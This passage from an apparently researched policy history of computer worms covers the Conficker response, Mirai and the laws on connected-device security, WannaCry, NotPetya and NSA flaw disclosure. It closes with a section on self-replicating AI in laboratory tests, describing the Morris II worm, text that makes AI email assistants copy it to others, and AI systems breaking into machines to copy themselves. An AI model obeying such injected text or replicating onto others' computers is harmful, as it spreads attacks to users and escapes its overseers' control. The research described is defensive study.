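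In August 2021, ICANN extended the process to registrars, the companies that sell addresses to the public, and renamed it the Security Response Waiver. Fessenden (2022), an ICANN director, wrote that registries had often used it with the police to disrupt botnets, some with hundreds of thousands of infected devices. Like CERT, the process did not need a legislature's approval, and it was still in regular use thirteen years after it began as an improvised exception in 2009.

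The process has a large gap, because it covers general domain endings such as .com but not national ones. National endings were the hardest part of the response to version C. Piscitello warned that even one day's wait for a court order could defeat the effort when the list of addresses to block changes daily. He also doubted that blocking could keep up with worm authors who generate more addresses.

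### The four questions for Conficker

ICANN adopted the emergency process, and security companies copied the Working Group's methods against later botnets. Several governments supported anti-botnet centres in these years, but Conficker was not the main reason; Finland had run a similar scheme since 2005.

The emergency process allows registries to act but does not require them to. The Working Group had no legal powers and no budget of its own. Some of the centres, including the German one, had public money.

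*Did it address the cause?* If the emergency process had existed in November 2008, registries could have started blocking addresses weeks earlier, but Conficker would have infected just as many machines. The process limits what controllers can do with a botnet after it has spread. The centres were meant to shrink botnets, which is closer to addressing the cause, but they had no measurable effect on Conficker's.

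The emergency process easily passes the five-year test, and the sinkholes were still collecting data in 2014. Anti-botnet centres were also spreading, and seven more had been announced in the European Union by 2015. Their growth shows that a policy can last and expand without good evidence that it works.

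## Mirai and the security of connected devices, 2016 onwards

While Conficker was fading, companies were selling cameras, video recorders and home routers that were small computers permanently connected to the internet. Most had few of the protections that Microsoft had voluntarily added to Windows after worms attacked it. In August 2016 a worm called Mirai began turning these devices into a botnet. Mirai was the first worm whose attacks contributed to laws on how companies must build their products, though this happened very slowly.

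### Sixty-two factory logins

Like ILOVEYOU, Mirai spread without exploiting a programming mistake. Many manufacturers gave every unit of a model the same username and password. Owners seldom changed them, and some devices made them hard to change. Mirai carried a list of 62 of these factory logins. Each infected device contacted internet addresses at random, and when it found another device that accepted remote logins, it tried ten from the list.

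*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic reaching 4.7 million monitored addresses, decoy devices and victims' records. The botnet emerged early on August 1, 2016. It had 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. At first it doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than Code Red or Blaster, partly because the devices were weak. Most of them sent under 250 bytes a second when searching for victims, while a machine infected with Slammer sent about 6,000 times as much. But the first reports of Mirai appeared on August 31, so it had a month to grow unnoticed.

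In September 2016 the botnet held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after someone released a version that also exploited a flaw in home routers. By late February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000. These figures count the devices active at the start of each hour. Counting every address that ever sent Mirai's traffic would have given 55 million, for the same reason that address counts exaggerated the size of Conficker. The November peak probably ended because the German provider Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically, whereas most other infected devices had no automatic update system.

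### The attack on Dyn

On September 21, Mirai's controllers flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, one of the largest attacks on record. Nine days later Mirai's source code appeared on a hackers' forum, and competing groups started building their own versions.

One of these groups made Mirai famous on October 21 by attacking Dyn, a company that helped browsers translate website names into internet addresses. Many users could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter for parts of the day. The attacker was probably after gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. Antonakakis and colleagues came to this conclusion because the targeted addresses at Dyn served Sony's PlayStation network and the same botnet was attacking other gaming companies that day. If so, the outage that prompted a decade of product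 regulation was a side effect of a feud or prank among gamers.

A House committee held a hearing on connected devices on November 16, less than four weeks after the attack. Bruce Schneier testified that companies often design and build such devices offshore, and that others then rebrand and resell them cheaply. Prosecutors again relied on existing criminal law. Three young men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai and received probation after helping the FBI with other cases. Punishing them could not stop the worm, because anyone could download its code.

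### Five laws and their delays

California acted first, when Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 327 on September 28, 2018. From January 1, 2020, the law required manufacturers to give each connected device "reasonable" security features suited to its function and the information it handles. For devices that people can log into from outside the home network, the law counts it as reasonable to give each unit its own password or to make the user set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can enforce the law. Oregon passed a similar one in 2019.

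The federal government regulated only its own purchases. Senator Mark Warner and three colleagues introduced the Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity Improvement Act in August 2017. It failed in that Congress, and President Trump signed a revised version on December 4, 2020. The Act required NIST to write security standards for the connected devices that federal agencies use. From December 2022, it barred agencies from buying devices that did not meet those standards, with some exceptions.

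Britain tried a voluntary approach before it passed a law. In October 2018 it published a code of practice with thirteen guidelines. The first three told companies to avoid default passwords, provide a public way to report flaws, and update software regularly. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a full standard in 2020. The government decided that too few companies were following the code, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. Since April 29, 2024, manufacturers have had to avoid shared default passwords, tell people how to report a flaw, and state how long they will supply security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

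The European Union's first security requirements for connected devices took effect in August 2025 under its existing law on radio equipment, which covers anything with Wi-Fi. The broader Cyber Resilience Act, signed in October 2024, covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

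The delays below run from August 1, 2016, the day Mirai emerged, to the nearest month.

| Law | Adopted | Duty enforceable from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 327 | September 2018 | January 1, 2020 | 3 years 5 months |
| US federal purchasing ban | December 2020 | December 4, 2022 | 6 years 4 months |
| UK product security Act | December 2022 | April 29, 2024 | 7 years 9 months |
| EU radio equipment rules | October 2021 | August 1, 2025 | 9 years |
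| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | October 2024 | September 11, 2026 | 10 years 1 month |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, in full | October 2024 | December 11, 2027 | 11 years 4 months |

Counting from the attack on Dyn would shorten each delay by less than three months. Some of the delay was deliberate, to give manufacturers time to redesign products, and ranged from 15 months in California to more than three years for most of the Cyber Resilience Act. Even so, most of the response came more than five years after the outbreak. By August 2021, only the two American laws in the table had passed, and only California's was enforceable.

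### How much of this did Mirai cause?

The Californian records suggest that Mirai was one cause among several. Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced SB 327 on February 13, 2017, less than four months after the attack on Dyn, according to Plural Policy's legislative tracker (*SB 327*). But it seems to have begun as a general privacy bill. In the March 20 draft, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB327* (2017), an amendment replaced the original clause with a new title on connected devices.

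Supporters did use the worm as an argument. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Support for SB-327 Information Privacy* (2017), a letter sent to Jackson that May, mentioned the attack on Dyn but gave more space to dolls that recorded children, ransomware that had locked hotel guests out of their rooms, and a company that had collected intimate data through its connected vibrators. Jackson held up one of the dolls at the committee hearing a week later. GovTech's *Tech Industry, Lawmakers at Odds Over Rules for Internet-Connected Devices* describes nearly an hour of testimony and questions but does not mention Mirai. Lobbyists for retailers and toy makers argued that existing laws were enough, and two Democrats voted for the bill only after Jackson promised to work with industry on its concerns.

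Later changes brought the bill closer to the security problem Mirai had exposed. The version introduced to the committee would have required devices to signal when they were collecting data, and companies to obtain consent. Ad Law Access' *California passes bill requiring reasonable security features for connected devices* (2018) calls the final version "lighter" because legislators had removed those duties. The final version kept the security duty and included a clause on passwords. The Center's letter discusses the 2017 bill in detail and never mentions a password rule, so legislators probably added it later. Privacy concerns seem to have started the bill and kept it moving, while Mirai probably helped shape the final text.

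The worm's influence is clearer in Washington than in Britain. Warner wrote to three federal agencies about insecure devices four days after the attack on Dyn, and the 2017 bill would have prohibited fixed passwords in devices sold to the government, though the final Act left such details to NIST. In Britain, Mirai gave officials a good example and a specific rule to put first, but they already aimed to make most online products "secure by default". That aim appeared in a national strategy published eleven days after the attack, and they must have written most of it before then.

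Mirai's link to the Cyber Resilience Act is weak. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2022, its main examples of the problem included the WannaCry worm of 2017 and an attack on a supplier of business software. Crediting Mirai with the rules against default passwords is safer than crediting it with all of European product security law.

### Why manufacturers got a law this time

Legislators could understand the remedy for Mirai, which was to give each device its own password. Earlier worms had no remedy that was as easy to understand. A rule against programming mistakes would have been hopeless in 1988, because nobody knew how to write software without them. Separate passwords cost the manufacturer very little, and anyone can check for them by comparing two cameras of the same model.

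A ready standard also helped, although Kingdon would predict one that existed before the policy window opened. Security specialists had criticised default passwords for years, but no detailed standard for consumer devices was ready in 2016. British officials and ETSI wrote one over the next four years, and Parliament then made three of its provisions compulsory. A policy window of only a few months would have closed before the standard was finished.

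The opportunity to regulate connected devices lasted partly because the attacks continued. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks by Mirai and its variants in five months, against 5,046 targets, including a Liberian telephone company and a Russian cooking blog. Officials saw new examples of device botnets every year, whereas public concern about Conficker had focused on a single date.

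Opposition was probably weaker too, because thousands of companies make these devices and many are based abroad. Even so, Hunton's *California enacts new requirements internet things manufacturers* lists the video game and electrical manufacturing associations among the opponents of SB 327 and a companion bill. Some manufacturers complained that the wording was too vague and that it missed companies that import foreign devices and sell them under their own labels. The complaint about importers was fair, since these were the sellers Schneier had warned about. A children's advocacy group sponsored the bills, and consumer and digital rights organisations supported them. Birkland's work on earthquakes suggests this support mattered because these groups were still arguing for rules two years after the attack. The Assembly passed SB 327 by 53 votes to 22 and the Senate approved the final text by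 28 to 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB327*.

Another reason is that market pressure was even less likely to work than it had been with Windows. Unlike Microsoft's business customers, the owner of a camera infected with Mirai might never notice, and so had no reason to pay more for a safer one.

### Do the rules work?

Voluntary advice achieved little. The British code of 2018 asked makers of connected consumer devices to give the public a way to report security flaws, which takes little more than a web page and somebody to read the messages. In surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, the share of makers that had done this rose from about 10% in 2018 to only about 27% in 2022. This supports the British decision to legislate, but it does not show how well companies have obeyed since 2024. California's law has not led to a prominent enforcement case.

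Botnets like Mirai still exist. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) describes Aisuru, a botnet of more than 500,000 connected devices and Android-based systems. It is about as big as Mirai was at its peak, but much more powerful. Aisuru accounted for about a third of the attack traffic on the network of Arelion, a company that carries internet traffic between countries. The largest attack Arelion observed reached 6.1 terabits a second, nearly ten times the size of the attack on Krebs. Cloudflare, which protects websites, recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits a second in late 2025, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. Faster home connections and better hardware probably explain much of the increase.

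In March 2026, police in several countries acted against Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf. CNews (2026), a Russian news site, reported three months later that the security company StormWall had seen no improvement in Russia. Overall attack counts are harder to interpret. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reported in September that attacks were becoming fewer but more intense, and that police work had had some effect. A month later, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) reported a sharp rise. Both reports also include attacks that don't involve cameras or routers, such as those from hijacked cloud servers.

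More attacks do not prove that the password rules failed, because the rules apply to new products, people keep routers and cameras for years, and the number of devices has grown. A better test is how botnets now get into devices, which Antonakakis and colleagues predicted well in 2017. They called better default passwords only "a first step" and expected attackers to move on to flaws in the devices' software.

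Evooo1Bot is a botnet that reuses Mirai's code. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the botnet's controllers relay their own traffic through infected devices. According to an analysis by the security company Fortinet, published in Japanese by ASCII.jp (2026), the botnet has been active since July 2026 and still guesses passwords. It also uses at least ten known software flaws, catalogued between 2007 and 2025, many of them in home routers. Unique passwords don't protect devices against these flaws. The British Act requires manufacturers to say how long they will provide updates, but lets them choose a short period. Among the laws in the table, the Cyber Resilience Act offers the strongest protection against such botnets, but its duty to supply updates won't apply for another year.

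### The US Cyber Trust Mark

For products sold to ordinary American buyers, the federal government chose a voluntary label instead of a rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024. Manufacturers can apply for the label if a product meets security standards, and shoppers can scan a code to see how long the company promises updates. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named a new organisation to run the scheme and said the agency did not intend to spend any federal money on it.

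Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over the Chinese joint venture and testing sites of UL Solutions, the company it had chosen as lead administrator. UL Solutions stepped down that December, which is why the scheme needed a new organisation. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a senior cybersecurity official under President Biden, who thought this a mistake. She said the FCC could have required the company to test products outside China.

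ioXt Alliance, a non-profit organisation, took over in April 2026. That October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, reported that commissioner Olivia Trusty was taking charge of the rollout. The FCC is still deciding basic matters such as where the label should go. According to Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a committee of interested parties wants companies to renew their certification every five years, while FCC staff prefer three because threats change quickly. The public can comment until December 23, 2026. More than ten years after Mirai, American shoppers still cannot buy a labelled product.

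The FCC has been tougher on particular manufacturers. The Tom's Hardware article *Asus routers gain FCC's 'Conditional Approval' for sale in the US* reports that rival router maker TP-Link remained "locked out" of the same approval. Restricting a supplier may reduce the risk of foreign spying, but it does not ensure that the remaining products are secure.

### The four questions for Mirai

Governments adopted more measures after Mirai than after any earlier worm in this history. The Californian, British and European laws bind manufacturers, and the federal Act binds agencies that buy devices. The Cyber Trust Mark is voluntary and has no federal funding.

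*Did they address the cause?* The password rules did so directly, since Mirai at first relied entirely on factory logins. It is less certain that they would have stopped it, because most of the infected devices were in countries without these laws. On September 21, 2016, ten countries held about 73% of the infected devices, led by Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. None of the ten was the United States, Britain or a member of the European Union. Even if all these laws had been in force years earlier, they would have directly covered at most about 27% of the botnet. The effect could have been much larger if manufacturers had changed their products for every market, which is often cheaper than making two versions. The Cyber Resilience Act also addresses the flaws that newer botnets use.

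California's law reached five years in force in January 2025 and remains in force. The British Act will reach five years in April 2029, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will do so in December 2032.

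## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread through a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, had built a tool called EternalBlue that used the flaw to take over computers without any action by their users. Halstead and Righetti cite a report that building the tool took NSA analysts nearly a year, and estimate that it cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The agency then used EternalBlue for at least five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

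On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other stolen NSA tools. Microsoft had released a patch on March 14, reportedly because the NSA had warned it after discovering the theft. The leak gave other attackers the hardest part of a worm to make. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya 74 days after it.

### How WannaCry stopped

WannaCry began spreading on the morning of Friday, May 12. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to a British official's report on the outbreak (Smart 2018, *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*). Renault stopped production at several factories, and the worm also hit Russia's interior ministry and Chinese universities.

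That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm contacted a meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered it for a few dollars, expecting to count infected machines, as the Conficker Working Group had done with its sinkholes. He didn't know that each copy of WannaCry checked the address before encrypting anything and stopped if it got an answer. His registration stopped most of the attack about seven hours after it began.

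Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it contained this "kill switch". Hutchins has pointed to signs in the code that the worm escaped before its creators meant to release it. His employer at the time, Kryptos Logic, calculated that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The switch protected fewer computers than that, because the worm could attack the same machine repeatedly.

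### How NotPetya left Ukraine

NotPetya had no kill switch. On June 27, Russian military intelligence released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. The attack used automatic updates, which had been one of the best defences against worms since Blaster, to deliver a worm. Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and with passwords it found on infected machines, so a computer with Microsoft's patch could still be infected by an unpatched computer on the same network. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

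NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine, where a government official said it had wiped a tenth of all computers. It spread within networks rather than searching the internet for new victims as WannaCry did. It still reached other countries because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm came close to wiping all of the company's data. One essential server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms* (Fei, 2026) reports that NotPetya reached at least 2,000 organisations in over 60 countries, including Russia.

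### What the worms cost

Most estimates of the damage from worms have no published method. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti therefore set aside the enormous figures for older worms and made their own estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think may be the costliest cyberattacks ever.

| Worm | Method | Result |
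|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Losses reported by eight companies, plus revenue lost by firms that depended on them | $9.1 billion |
| NotPetya | A Ukrainian minister's estimate of national losses, scaled up by other countries' incomes | $2.6 billion |
| WannaCry | NotPetya's cost per machine, multiplied by 230,000 machines | At most about $4 billion |
| WannaCry | Costs to English hospitals, scaled up to the world | About $1 billion |

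The first method, from a 2023 study by the economist Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, is the best. They found $1.8 billion in direct losses, then compared the victims' customers with similar firms that had other suppliers. The customers had lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. This may overstate the harm, since some of that money went to competitors, but the study also left out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion.

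Their figure of about $1 billion for WannaCry is much less reliable, as they acknowledge. It starts from an estimate that the worm cost English hospitals £6 million. If they had instead assumed that the health service's share of the damage matched its share of the world economy, published estimates of its costs from the worm would have implied a global total of $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

Both worms could have been far worse. The number of machines with WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch took effect. At that rate, the number infected after another *t* hours would have been

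230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2)

Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version of either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. The worst case is a WannaCry with no kill switch and no patch available, or a NotPetya designed to spread everywhere. The insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a similar outbreak in 2019 and estimated the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion. Simple extrapolation from WannaCry gives $3.9 trillion, which Halstead and Righetti think is too high. It assumes that none of the roughly 400 million computers running a vulnerable version of Windows had been patched, that the worm reached all of them in another 13 hours, and that the cost per machine stayed the same. In practice, owners would have disconnected their machines, the worm would have run short of new computers to infect, and a company that has already closed because a tenth of its computers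 are down loses little more when the rest fail. Halstead and Righetti expect the same worms would do less damage today, because Windows 10 resisted both and security has improved since.

The world had two warning shots within seven weeks in 2017. Each could have been perhaps ten to a hundred times larger if not for luck or the attacker's choice of target.

### The hospitals

WannaCry did its most visible damage in England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances. The worm locked 34 of them out of computers. Most of the other 46 either shut down their own systems as a precaution, because no central advice had reached them, or shared data with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general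 practitioners' surgeries.

WannaCry forced five hospitals to send some emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 people with suspected cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. The NHS reported no harm to patients. The usual figure of 19,494 cancelled appointments is an estimate. Officials counted 6,912 cancelled first appointments and added about 1.8 follow-up appointments for each, the normal ratio. Nobody counted cancelled visits to general practitioners.

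The auditors described failures like those GAO had seen in 1988 and 2000. The NHS had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it locally, so trusts reported the worm to different national bodies and some called the police. E-mail was down in many places, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

The health service had plenty of warning. In July 2016 the Department of Health learned from two official reviews that cyberattacks could cut doctors off from patient records, but it did not formally reply until July 2017, two months after the worm. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It sent alerts about Microsoft's patch in March and April 2017, but according to Smart, none of the 80 affected trusts had applied it. NHS Digital could advise trusts but could not give them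 orders, and the department had no way of checking whether they followed the advice.

Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had been available for 59 days. Many people blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, but only about 5% of the health service's machines ran it.

In a statement carried in WiredGov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the NHS was lucky that the worm struck on a Friday afternoon in summer and that somebody found the kill switch fairly quickly.

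### What the NHS did about it

Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care, made 22 recommendations in February 2018. They included a security standard that every NHS organisation should plan to meet by June 2021, a board member responsible for data security in each organisation, and a national rehearsal every year. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee found it "alarming" that the NHS had not yet carried out the recommendations, as BBC News' *NHS ransomware attack response criticised* reported. By then inspectors had visited 200 trusts. ITPro's *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment* reports that all of them failed, some because they still hadn't installed critical patches.

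The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) reports £61 million spent on local systems in the first year after WannaCry and £150 million planned for the next three, part of a total of more than £250 million by 2021. That total is nearly three times the department's rough estimate of what WannaCry cost the NHS, £92 million. The department assumed that the attack stopped 1% of a week's care, worth £19 million, and that computer specialists cost £500,000 during the attack. The remaining £72 million is for repairs over the following weeks, which the department estimated from each organisation's size and level of disruption because it had too few reports of actual costs for a firm figure.

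*Securing cyber resilience in health and care*, the Department of Health and Social Care's progress report of November 2019, lists 17 of the 22 recommendations as implemented. Four were unfinished, including the security standard, and the department had left one to local organisations. It then closed the programme and moved the remaining work into a strategy that was due in 2020 but came out in 2023. The evidence for some of the 17 also looks weak, because it came from a questionnaire in which organisations assessed themselves. By that measure, 97% of more than 27,000 health and care organisations met the required standards, only a year and a half after every trust that inspectors visited had failed.

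Better evidence comes from two urgent alerts in 2019 about Windows flaws that a worm could have used. Trusts took 18 weeks to deal with the first, BlueKeep. WannaCry had arrived little more than eight weeks after the flaw it used was patched, so a worm that arrived as quickly in 2019 would again have found vulnerable hospitals. For the second alert, DejaBlue, the department had a new procedure, and trusts finished in three weeks. If they had acted that quickly in 2017, WannaCry would have found hardly any vulnerable hospital computers, apart from scanners and other equipment that trusts could not patch themselves.

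The new procedure worked partly because the department could now send a formal legal demand to any trust that did not respond. It had this power under regulations that took effect in May 2018, and Smart lists their enforcement among the actions that followed WannaCry. But Britain would have had to pass the regulations anyway, because they implemented a European Union directive on network security that the European Commission had proposed in 2013 and the EU had adopted in July 2016, ten months before the worm. WannaCry gave the department a reason to use the regulations, which it might not otherwise have done.

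### After the attention moved on

The later record is discouraging. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, and the resulting delays contributed to a patient's death. Patient Safety Learning (2026), summarising a report in the Health Service Journal, notes that Synnovis lacked multifactor authentication, a basic precaution that requires more than a password to log in. In 2019 the department had marked as "fully implemented" a recommendation that NHS organisations plan for the loss of critical suppliers. In June 2026 NHS England raised its cyber risk rating to the maximum, 25 out of 25. A higher rating can reflect more capable attackers as well as poor defences, but this one suggests that spending £250 million did not solve the problem.

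Other parts of government also had weak security. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* (January 2025), which did not cover the NHS, found significant gaps in 58 critical systems and reported that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that central government began moving away from mandatory security controls in September 2026, after further criticism from auditors.

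### Washington and the secret flaws

Unlike any earlier outbreak, the worms raised the question in the United States of whether a government should tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The White House already used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide this. FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017) explains that officials weighed a flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open, and that former participants said the process favoured disclosure. But the process was only a National Security Council policy, and the NSA had still kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploited to itself.

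On May 17, five days after WannaCry, members of both parties introduced the PATCH Act in the House and Senate. The official summary, US Congress' *PATCH Act of 2017* (2017), describes a review board that would set and publish policies on whether, when and with whom the government should share a flaw. The Department of Homeland Security would have led the board, with the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Commerce Department as members. Congress would have received regular reports.

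Much of the thinking behind the bill already existed, which helps explain how it was ready in five days. In June 2016 two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, had published a proposal to make the process more formal. Kingdon's theory would therefore have given the bill a fair chance, but neither version got out of committee. ProPublica's *S.1157* (2017) lists no major action on the Senate version after the day it was introduced. A milder bill, which would only have required Homeland Security to report on how it disclosed flaws, passed the House in January 2018 but died in the Senate.

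Some specialists opposed the whole idea. *the patch act* (2017), a critical blog post, argued that the government cannot know which flaws it will need or which ones its adversaries will find, and that foreign governments would not report flaws to American companies in return. It also pointed out that WannaCry had spread despite a patch. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and Windows XP users would have received it free, because Microsoft supported XP until 2014. The NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, the value of which outsiders cannot judge.

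On November 15, 2017, the White House published a charter for the government's existing process of deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The charter named the agencies involved, set out what they should consider, and provided for yearly reports. It probably removed much of the remaining pressure for a law. But it had the NSA administer the process, exempted some flaws that the government had learned of under confidentiality agreements, and left any later president free to change the rules. In 2019 Congress required yearly reports to its intelligence committees. The government released its first public figure in early 2025. It had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it did not say how many it had kept.

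### Naming and punishing states

WannaCry and NotPetya came from governments, not from the students, hobbyists and criminals behind most earlier worms, so the police could do little. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, and in February 2018 it joined Britain and other allies in blaming Russia for NotPetya. American prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer in September 2018 and against six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020. None of them has appeared in an American court, and they are unlikely to unless they travel abroad.

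The European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks on July 30, 2020, more than three years after the worms. It froze the assets of three organisations and six people and barred the people from entering the EU. The sanctions were for both worms and some spying operations. The EU adopted the legal framework for them in May 2019, but its governments had been preparing a joint response to cyberattacks since before WannaCry. They agreed on the outline of that response on June 19, 2017, eight days before NotPetya. The worms probably made it easier to agree on whom to punish.

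It is unclear whether any of this deterred anyone. No worm has done comparable damage since 2017, but that could be because of the sanctions, better security, or Russia's discovery that a worm aimed at Ukraine could spread to Russian companies.

### Who pays

NotPetya infected about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action". Merck sued in New Jersey and won. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023. It found that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that had nothing to do with a war and had been infected through accounting software. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

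Insurers had already started rewriting their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies, starting March 31, 2023. The exclusion must cover attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself, as NotPetya arguably did to Ukraine. Insurers may still cover computers outside the affected country, such as Merck's, but must be clear about whether they do.

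This is one of the few changes that followed directly from the worms' cost, and it did nothing to prevent another worm. It may encourage large companies to protect themselves better, since they can no longer count on an insurer, but the victims of another attack like NotPetya could also bear more of the loss themselves.

### Why software makers still faced no liability

The $10 billion in damage did not lead to rules making software companies pay for insecure products, partly because others were easier to blame. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, so the hospitals that hadn't installed it looked careless. The NSA looked worse, because WannaCry used an exploit leaked from the agency. Microsoft, whose product contained the flaw, became one of the government's leading critics. Two days after the outbreak, its president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk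 missiles from the US military. After NotPetya, attention turned to Russia.

The firm most directly at fault for NotPetya was probably the small company that made the accounting software M.E.Doc. Ukrainian police said it had ignored repeated warnings about its security, and threatened to prosecute. But it could not have paid even 1% of the damage. Liability works best against a company rich enough to pay, such as Microsoft, but Microsoft had a respectable defence because its newest product had largely withstood both worms. From October 2017, it also left the outdated file-sharing feature that EternalBlue exploited out of most new copies of Windows, though one of its engineers had been urging customers to abandon the feature since 2016.

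The defence is incomplete because Microsoft itself decided when free support for old versions ended. Hospitals could not easily replace a scanner whose software was no longer supported when the machine might work for another decade. Microsoft was able to supply a patch for Windows XP, and released one for free just after WannaCry struck. A duty to patch dangerous flaws in old products that are still widely used would have been a reasonable response, but no legislature had a draft ready.

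In March 2023, twenty years after the strategy that left security to the market, President Biden's administration proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Congress has not passed such a law. In the European Union, a revised directive on defective products is due to apply to software from December 9, 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not have helped Merck or the NHS.

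### The four questions for WannaCry and NotPetya

Governments and insurers adopted substantial measures: the NHS programme, the charter, sanctions and the Lloyd's exclusions. The European Commission also used WannaCry to help make its case for the Cyber Resilience Act.

*Was it binding or funded?* The NHS programme was funded, and its legal force came from the older EU directive. The sanctions bind banks and companies in the EU, and the exclusions bind insurers at Lloyd's, but the charter binds no one outside the executive branch.

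The NHS programme came closest to addressing the cause. If its three-week procedure had existed in March 2017, WannaCry would have been a minor event in English hospitals, though it would have spread just as fast elsewhere. The charter might not have changed anything, because a similar process was already running while the NSA kept the flaw secret. Sanctions address the cause only if they deter attacks, and the exclusions don't address it.

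*Was it still operating five years later?* In 2022 the charter was still in force, the EU had kept its sanctions framework, and the NHS still had the security operations centre it had set up after WannaCry. The Lloyd's rule will not reach five years until March 2028.

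## Self-replicating AI in laboratory tests, 2024–2026

WannaCry and NotPetya relied on a tool that had taken NSA analysts nearly a year to build. A worm that uses an AI model might not need such a tool, because it could look for whatever weakness each machine has. To copy itself onto somebody else's computer, an AI system has to break in, transfer its files and get a working model running there. Early experiments tested only some of these steps. By the middle of 2026, researchers had combined all three on machines they had deliberately made easy to attack.

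### Early tests, 2024–2025

Morris II, the first well-known AI worm, was a piece of text. Security researchers demonstrated it in 2024 and named it after the 1988 worm. An AI e-mail assistant that processed a message containing the text would repeat it in other messages, which carried it to other people's assistants. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out that the model in such cases is mainly the environment the worm spreads through, not the attacker. An outbreak of Morris II would not be a self-replicating AI incident, because only the text would be copied, not the AI systems.

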